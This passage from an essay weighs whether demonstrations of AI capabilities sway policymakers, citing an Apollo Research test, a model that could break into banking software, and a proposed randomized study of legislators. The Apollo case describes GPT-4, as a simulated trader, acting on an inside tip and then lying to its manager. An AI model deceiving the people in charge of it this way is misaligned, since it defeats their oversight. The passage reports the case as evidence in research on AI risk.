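Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, brought a more relevant demonstration to the Bletchley summit. GPT-4, playing a share trader in a simulated company, traded on an inside tip and then denied to its manager that it had done so. This bore directly on AI risk because it was evidence about AI deceiving the people in charge of it. But governments published their declaration on the first day of the summit, and diplomats usually settle such texts beforehand, so the demonstration can hardly have influenced it.

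Mythos is the best example of a capability that led officials to act, and it did so without a staged demonstration. The model could apparently break into software that banks depend on, which gave Bessent an urgent reason to call their chief executives. A review policy followed within about two months. But officials were acting on a danger to banks and national security, and companies could decline the review.

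None of these cases shows that a demonstration changed a legislator's vote. Researchers could test this by offering a live demonstration to a random half of legislators' offices and a written briefing to the rest, then counting who sponsored or voted for an AI bill. The study would need many offices. If 20% of the briefing group supported the bill, even 100 offices in each group would be enough to reliably detect an effect only if the demonstration raised support to at least about 38%.
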